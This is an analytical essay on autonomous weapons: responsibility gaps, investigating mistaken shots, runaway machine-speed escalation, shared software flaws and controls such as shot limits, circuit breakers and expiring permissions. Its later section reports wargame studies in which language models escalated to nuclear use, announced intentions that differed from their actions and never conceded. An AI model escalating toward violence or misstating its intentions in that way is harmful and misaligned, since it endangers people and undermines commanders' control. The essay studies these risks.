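In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made one of the two best-known arguments that autonomous machines leave nobody to blame. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it, and that the makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to do either. He concluded that society must then give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

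Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. A just war, in his view, requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considered three candidates:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and do not control what it chooses.
- The commander who sends it out does not choose its targets either, so blaming her for its decisions would be unfair.
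- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Hepworth and colleagues reject the premise. They argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because a hierarchy of people always makes the decisions that lead up to deployment. The U.S. Army's doctrine, which holds commanders solely responsible for what their subordinates do, fits this view. The chain does identify people, but Sparrow's doubt was whether it would be fair to blame the officer who launched the weapon for a choice she neither made nor foresaw, not whether an investigator could find her.

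Devitt's conditions for blame offer a better answer. A person is morally responsible if she was free to decide, had the knowledge and ability to do so, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander who sends Group 2 into a busy strait with "weapons free" can foresee that it may hit something harmless, even if she can't predict what or when, so she is responsible for taking that risk. The same holds for engineers who hide a poor test result and for officials who field the software anyway.

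This closes much, but not all, of the gap. Even after thorough testing and a careful order, the software could still fail in a way nobody could have anticipated. Some would call that an accident, like a faulty fuse that makes a shell fall short. Sparrow would probably reply that a fuse doesn't select targets. The disagreement is hard to settle in general, but such failures should be rarer when orders are narrow and software stops learning before its final tests.

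Criminal law leaves a wider gap in responsibility than morality does. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't readily apply. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal, which usually requires proof of intent or something close to it. A careless order might end the commander's career and require the state to pay compensation without leading to a conviction.

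A rule that the commander always answers for everything creates the opposite danger. It could make her what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. If a default setting made Group 2 fire and no screen displayed that setting, punishing the commander would protect the people who chose the setting.

### Telling a bad order from a bad interpretation

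Dividing blame fairly requires evidence beyond the wreckage, which can look the same after different failures. Suppose Group 2 shoots down a rescue helicopter at 07:12. The order may have been too broad, for example by allowing fire at "any aircraft that approaches". The order may have specified uncrewed interceptors, but the software that translated it may have dropped the word "uncrewed". The translation may have been correct, but the cameras may have misidentified the helicopter as a drone. Or the commander may have withdrawn permission at 07:11 in a message that never arrived.

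The following records would help an investigator to separate them.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The original order, and what the commander's screen displayed at the time | Whether the order was reasonable given what the commander knew |
| The software's version of the order, with every detail it added | Whether the meaning changed in translation |
| The restatement that the commander approved, and how long she had to read it | Whether she had a real chance to catch the mistake |
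| The software version and its default settings | Whether a default filled a gap in the order |
| Raw sensor data, position and clock readings, next to the software's conclusions from them | Whether the group misidentified the target or its own location |
| Every message, with the times of sending and receipt | Whether a correction reached the group |
| The limits in force at each decision, and the actions they ruled out | Whether a control measure failed or was missing |

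The raw data matter because a log that contains only the software's conclusions would list an "interceptor" at 07:12, with nothing to check that label against. An investigator also needs more than the condensed log that suits a supervisor, because the error may have begun during a stretch that the software classified as uneventful. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards can't replace the full log, because it may be plausible without describing what produced the action.

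The investigator can first check whether the shot was within the limits of the original order. If it wasn't, the fault lies in the translation, the sensors, the communications or the way the software applied the limits. If it was, the investigator can check whether a competent reader would have interpreted the order as the software did, by giving several officers the order and the sensor data up to 07:12, without telling them what happened next, and asking what they would have done. If most of them would have fired, the order or the data was misleading. If hardly any would have, the software probably misinterpreted the order.

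The officers should judge whether the software's interpretation was reasonable, even if it differed from their own. Shattuck's study suggests that many human officers would also fail a strict test of agreement.

Engineers can also rerun the software on the same data with one word of the order changed, which a court cannot do with a lieutenant's decision. If Group 2 holds fire when "any aircraft" becomes "any uncrewed aircraft", the wording made the difference. If it fires either way, something else caused the error. Some software gives different answers to the same input, so engineers would need to run each version many times.

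None of this is possible if the records are lost with the aircraft. Each aircraft could pass a copy of its key decisions to the rest of its group, which needs only a short-range link, and send the full record to headquarters when contact returns. The commander and the manufacturer may both have reasons to alter the record, so neither should hold the only copy.

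## What happens when autonomous forces fight faster than people can decide

In machine-speed combat, the commander may have only seconds to stop Group 2 from firing, and most of them will pass before she understands what is happening. By then her influence comes almost entirely from the order she has already given. That order affects how the group responds to an attack, how many aircraft can make the same mistake, and how long a permission outlasts the reason for it.

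### When each side answers the other

Suppose an enemy interceptor fires one missile at Group 2. The two sides' machines then take turns firing back, once a second, and each response is 1.2 times as strong as the attack before it. A person needs 20 seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and intervene. By then, the latest response is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as strong as the first shot. If each response were only 0.9 times as strong as the last, it would have shrunk to about 12% of the first shot's strength.

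| Strength of each answer, relative to the attack before it | Response after 5 seconds | After 20 seconds | After 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 38 | 1,470 |
| 1.3 | 3.7 | 190 | 36,000 |

Twenty seconds may be optimistic, because people have to diagnose a problem before they can correct it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Scharre wrote in 2016 for the Center for a New American Security, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The first chain of failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open.

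In practice, a force's ammunition is limited. If the strength of each response is counted in missiles, the commander's side would fire eight salvos in the first 15 seconds and use up almost exactly the 48 missiles that its 24 aircraft carry. Someone who intervened after 20 seconds would be too late to prevent any of the launches. If the order allowed each of the four groups only two shots, the force could fire at most eight missiles, however long the commander took to intervene.

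The limit has to apply to the total number of missiles fired. If the order capped each salvo at four missiles but allowed any number of salvos, the force would still empty its magazines, only more slowly.

A detailed order can set how many missiles a force fires in response, for example one for each interceptor that fires. An order such as "Protect the convoy" leaves the number to the software, and a sensible rule can then escalate the fight quickly. If each missile has an 80% chance of hitting, software that requires at least a 95% chance of stopping an interceptor will fire two. If the enemy's software follows the same rule, each reply will be twice as large as the last, although neither commander chose to escalate. Engineers could test for this before a mission by running the software against a copy of itself in a simulator.

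One side can also end the growth alone, because the growth depends on the product of the two sides' rates. If the enemy answers at 1.2 times and Group 2 at less than 0.83 times, the exchange dies out. If Group 2 answers at 0.75 times, the exchange shrinks to about a third of its original strength in 20 seconds. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. However, those protocols were about avoiding collisions. In a fight, an enemy could exploit Group 2's restraint and shoot down more of its aircraft.

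### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre calls this kind of runaway exchange a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused in financial markets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that people can't intervene in a market within milliseconds, and that military systems might escalate just as quickly.

In the best-known flash crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators traced it partly to one automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The trader had told a program to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Other programs rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the trader's program sell faster. Economists have disputed how much this order contributed,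 but it shows how a short instruction can permit far more than its author intended. A minimum price would have stopped the program even if nobody had noticed the crash.

A five-second trading halt on the Chicago futures exchange gave buyers time to return. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers that suspend trading in an individual stock when its price moves too fast. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard.

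An exchange is a neutral authority that can see every trade and halt everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping. Two hostile forces have no such authority over them, and one that stops alone may invite an attack. A sunk ship is also a permanent loss, whereas exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades of 6 May.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in another way, because weapons take time to travel. A missile flying at 600 metres per second takes about 17 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. One reply per second is more plausible in jamming, cyberattacks and very close-range shooting than in a battle between distant fleets. People usually have the least chance to help in those fast exchanges.

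The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military circuit breaker that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once fighting passes a set intensity. One side could build this without the other's agreement. In the strait, the order might read, "If your group fires twice within a minute, stop shooting, scatter and report." Each group needs its own breaker, as with the limit on shots. Unlike a limit on total shots, a breaker can stop a sudden burst while still letting a group fire several times over an hour. But an enemy who learned the threshold could trigger the breaker with decoys and attack during the pause.

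### One flaw in 24 aircraft

A force can also do great damage without any response from the enemy if all its machines make the same mistake. Suppose each of the 24 aircraft has a 1% chance of misidentifying a rescue helicopter as an interceptor. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 24 make the mistake is 1 in 10⁴⁸. If the aircraft instead share a software flaw that the helicopter has a 1% chance of triggering, the chance that all 24 make the mistake is 1%.

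| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of aircraft that err | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 21% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more err | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 24 err | Effectively zero | 1% |

The average is the same in both cases, so the commander can't tell which kind of force she has from a test report that gives only an error rate. The force with the shared flaw would even look safer in most exercises, because it would usually make no mistakes.

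CNAS argues that one person's error can kill many, but people differ enough that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A common argument for broad orders relies on this variation. Four lieutenants who interpret "protect the convoy" for themselves will probably not all misread it. When four groups of aircraft run the same software, however, if one misreads the order, the others probably will too, so letting each group decide adds no independent judgement. Detailed orders can also cause shared errors, since a wrong coordinate sent to every group misleads them all.

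The commander could put different software on half the aircraft. If each version had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all 24 to error would fall to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least 12 failed would rise to about 2%. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because separately written programs tend to fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two image recognisers trained on similar pictures could easily fail on the same images.

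An order can limit a shared error without new software by staggering permissions. For example, it might allow only Group 1 to shoot at first, and the other groups only after the commander had reviewed the report of Group 1's first shot. A flaw could then affect at most six aircraft before she could notice it. This would work poorly if all four groups came under attack at once.

### The Patriot shootdowns

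Two friendly-fire incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a human supervisor may add little when time is short. In the first, an air defense system misidentified a British Tornado and shot it down, even though a person had to approve the shot.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A separate safeguard, the Tornado's transponder that identified it as friendly, had failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery could have used another set of identification codes but had not loaded them.

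*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the U.S. Central Command investigation also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The order therefore permitted the mistake, and the person who was supposed to catch it relied on the same classification as the machine. CNAS reports that an internal Army investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

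After that incident, Patriot crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April, a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile. The track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator switched the battery to "ready" so that it could respond, but it was in automatic firing mode and fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it had homed in on that aircraft.

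The operator either didn't know about the firing mode or had forgotten it. Because of that earlier setting, a command that seemed to mean "prepare" meant "fire". Orders to the aircraft in the strait could go wrong in the same way. If the commander radios "permission renewed", the software might give Group 2 another 15 minutes, another two shots or both. The two incidents show that adding a human approval or a standby mode may not add an independent check. They can't show how often supervision fails, and no one investigates the cases where an operator correctly held fire.

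### Orders that outlive the situation

A detailed order goes out of date quickly because it depends on many assumptions. If it relies on ten separate facts about the next hour, and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. Group 2 might keep searching an empty harbour because the order gave it no reason to look elsewhere.

A broad order usually works better after changes like that, but it can leave a dangerous permission in force. Suppose the two governments agree to a ceasefire at 07:20, while Group 2 is out of contact. An order to shoot at interceptors until 07:15 has already expired, but an order to protect the convoy still applies, and the software may treat an interceptor flying home as a threat. A human pilot might guess from the other side's behavior that there was a ceasefire, but software can do that only if its designers have prepared it for that possibility.

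An order's purpose can remain in force longer than its permission to shoot, as in Group 2's order, because a mistaken search does little harm.

Some weapons can't be recalled after launch. CNAS compares two that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be aimed at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for a radar to attack. Each destroys at most one target, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find the wrong one. An operator who stops launching Harpies may be unable to recall those already in the air. An autonomous drone that carries several missiles could attack one wrong target after another.

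Even when a force can be recalled, a recall message may not reach every machine. If each of the 24 aircraft has a 90% chance of receiving it, the chance that they all do is 8%, and on average two or three miss it. Sending the message three times would raise the chance that they all receive it to about 98% if the attempts were independent. Repetition would not help if the enemy were jamming the whole strait, because every attempt would fail for the same reason.

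A permission that expires unless someone renews it, like Group 2's, avoids this problem because the shooting stops even if no message gets through. American nuclear bombers used a similar procedure during the Cold War, flying to a set point and turning back unless they received an order to continue.

### Evidence from wargames

No public records show two large autonomous forces fighting each other at machine speed, so researchers have turned to games. The best known is a wargame that RAND, a US research institute, ran for a 2020 report on deterrence and thinking machines. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes a future in which China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether making decisions at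 machine speed would cause conflicts to escalate just as fast.

Junichi Fukuda describes the wargame's moves in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. China then began submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When it also shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft, the United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets. According to Wong, the first human deaths made it "a different game".

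RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account suggests that speed was only part of the explanation. The players misunderstood a move that an AI had recommended, and attacking uncrewed craft seemed to carry little risk until the other side responded. The first deaths came after the American and Japanese side decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which sounds more like deliberate retaliation than a machine reacting too fast.

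Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. During an exercise, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. A commander who signals this way risks accidental fire without knowing whether the enemy will notice.

This was one exploratory game without a comparison group, so it can't show that the same players would have escalated less with slower machines. War on the Rocks describes experimental wargames, which address this problem by having some groups play with the new technology and others without it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a randomised design in early 2023, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Its games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, so they tested how people react to the enemy's machines rather than how the machines behave.

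*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND project closer to the scale of the strait. The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in fights between company-sized units. The machines perform only as well as the designers' rules allow, so the game is better for exploring tactics than for estimating how often real software would fail.

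### Language models in simulated crises

Other studies put language models in charge of imaginary countries or ask them for advice, rather than having them control swarms. Most of the models' choices concern diplomacy, mobilisation and nuclear weapons, in turns that represent days or stages of a crisis. The studies may help explain how a model interprets a broad instruction under pressure, but they don't measure what Group 2 would do with two missiles.

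*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. Eight copies of a model each governed a nation for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tried five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

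All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline afterwards. With GPT-3.5, the average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, in no pattern the researchers could predict. But most of the increases from start to end were not statistically significant. GPT-4 never chose nuclear weapons, though a version of it without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive. The models are also several generations old.

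A successor, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), uses the same design to study legal and moral harm in settings based on possible future conflict zones. This is closer to the choices involved in an order to shoot, although the models still play nations.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that could differ from its action. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

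Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends with all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. Still, military orders ordinarily include deadlines such as "by 08:00", and engineers should check whether these make a model more willing to use force as the hour approaches.

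Payne also built in accidents that occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one. The opponent was shown the move but not told it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had replaced a less aggressive choice. This supports keeping a margin below any dangerous threshold, because a force that operates just inside its limits has no room for a mistake, whether its commander or its software chose those limits.

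The 95% figure reflects the design of the games as much as the models. There were only 21 games, every one produced a winner, and the briefings gave the leaders reasons to press on. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models separate multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, individual models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of their answers. Models evidently behave very differently when answering a single question than in a long contest, so neither figure is a fixed property of the models.

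When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. This inconsistency matters more to a commander than how often the models chose nuclear options. An order that worked in one rehearsal may produce different behavior in the real operation, and a small change in wording may have a larger effect than its author expects.

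These studies rarely compare the models with people in the same position, so it's hard to know whether a reckless choice came from the model or from a game that rewarded recklessness. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does make this comparison, giving six models the briefings and options that business students had received in four simulations. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

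### When waiting is more dangerous

The case for delegation is strongest in defence, where a late decision can be as bad as a wrong one. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in 83 seconds. If a person needs 20 seconds to approve a response, the ship may lose its chance of a second shot. Fukuda points out that systems that protect vehicles from anti-tank rockets, and many defences against cyberattacks, have to react without waiting for a person.

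In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun was in standby mode and never fired. The crew made other mistakes, including detecting the missiles too late, but a gun set to fire automatically might have saved some of the sailors.

People under pressure also kill by mistake. In July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. The Patriot's record is mixed as well. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the system a "substantial success" in 2003 because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, according to MIT Technology Review.

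Whether human approval saves lives depends on how many mistaken shots it prevents and how often it delays the response to a real attack. Suppose two out of every three alarms are false, as in the earlier example with gulls and hobby drones. Suppose also that a person catches half of the false alarms but approves the response to a real attack too late one time in five. For every 15 alarms, approval then prevents five mistaken shots and lets one attack through, on average.

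If Group 2 is defending only itself, the delay loses a fifth of an uncrewed aircraft on average, which is reasonable to accept to avoid a shot that might kill someone. If it is defending a ship, and a successful attack would kill 30 people on average, the delay loses six lives on average. Approval would then be worthwhile only if a mistaken shot would kill more than six people on average, and most false alarms would be gulls. If the supervisor trusts the system, as the Patriot crew did, approval adds delay without catching any false alarms.

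This calculation leaves out the risk of starting a war. In a tense peace, one mistaken shot at a neighbour's crewed aircraft could lead to far more deaths than those on board, which is a reason to require human approval even when it is slow. Once fighting has begun and missiles are approaching a crewed ship, the case for letting the machine fire without approval is stronger.

The risk of losing communications strengthens the case for delegation, because an enemy can stop a group that needs approval to fire by jamming its radio. A commander who fears losing contact might also be tempted to order an attack early, while she still can. Giving the group narrow permission in advance to defend the convoy would reduce that pressure.
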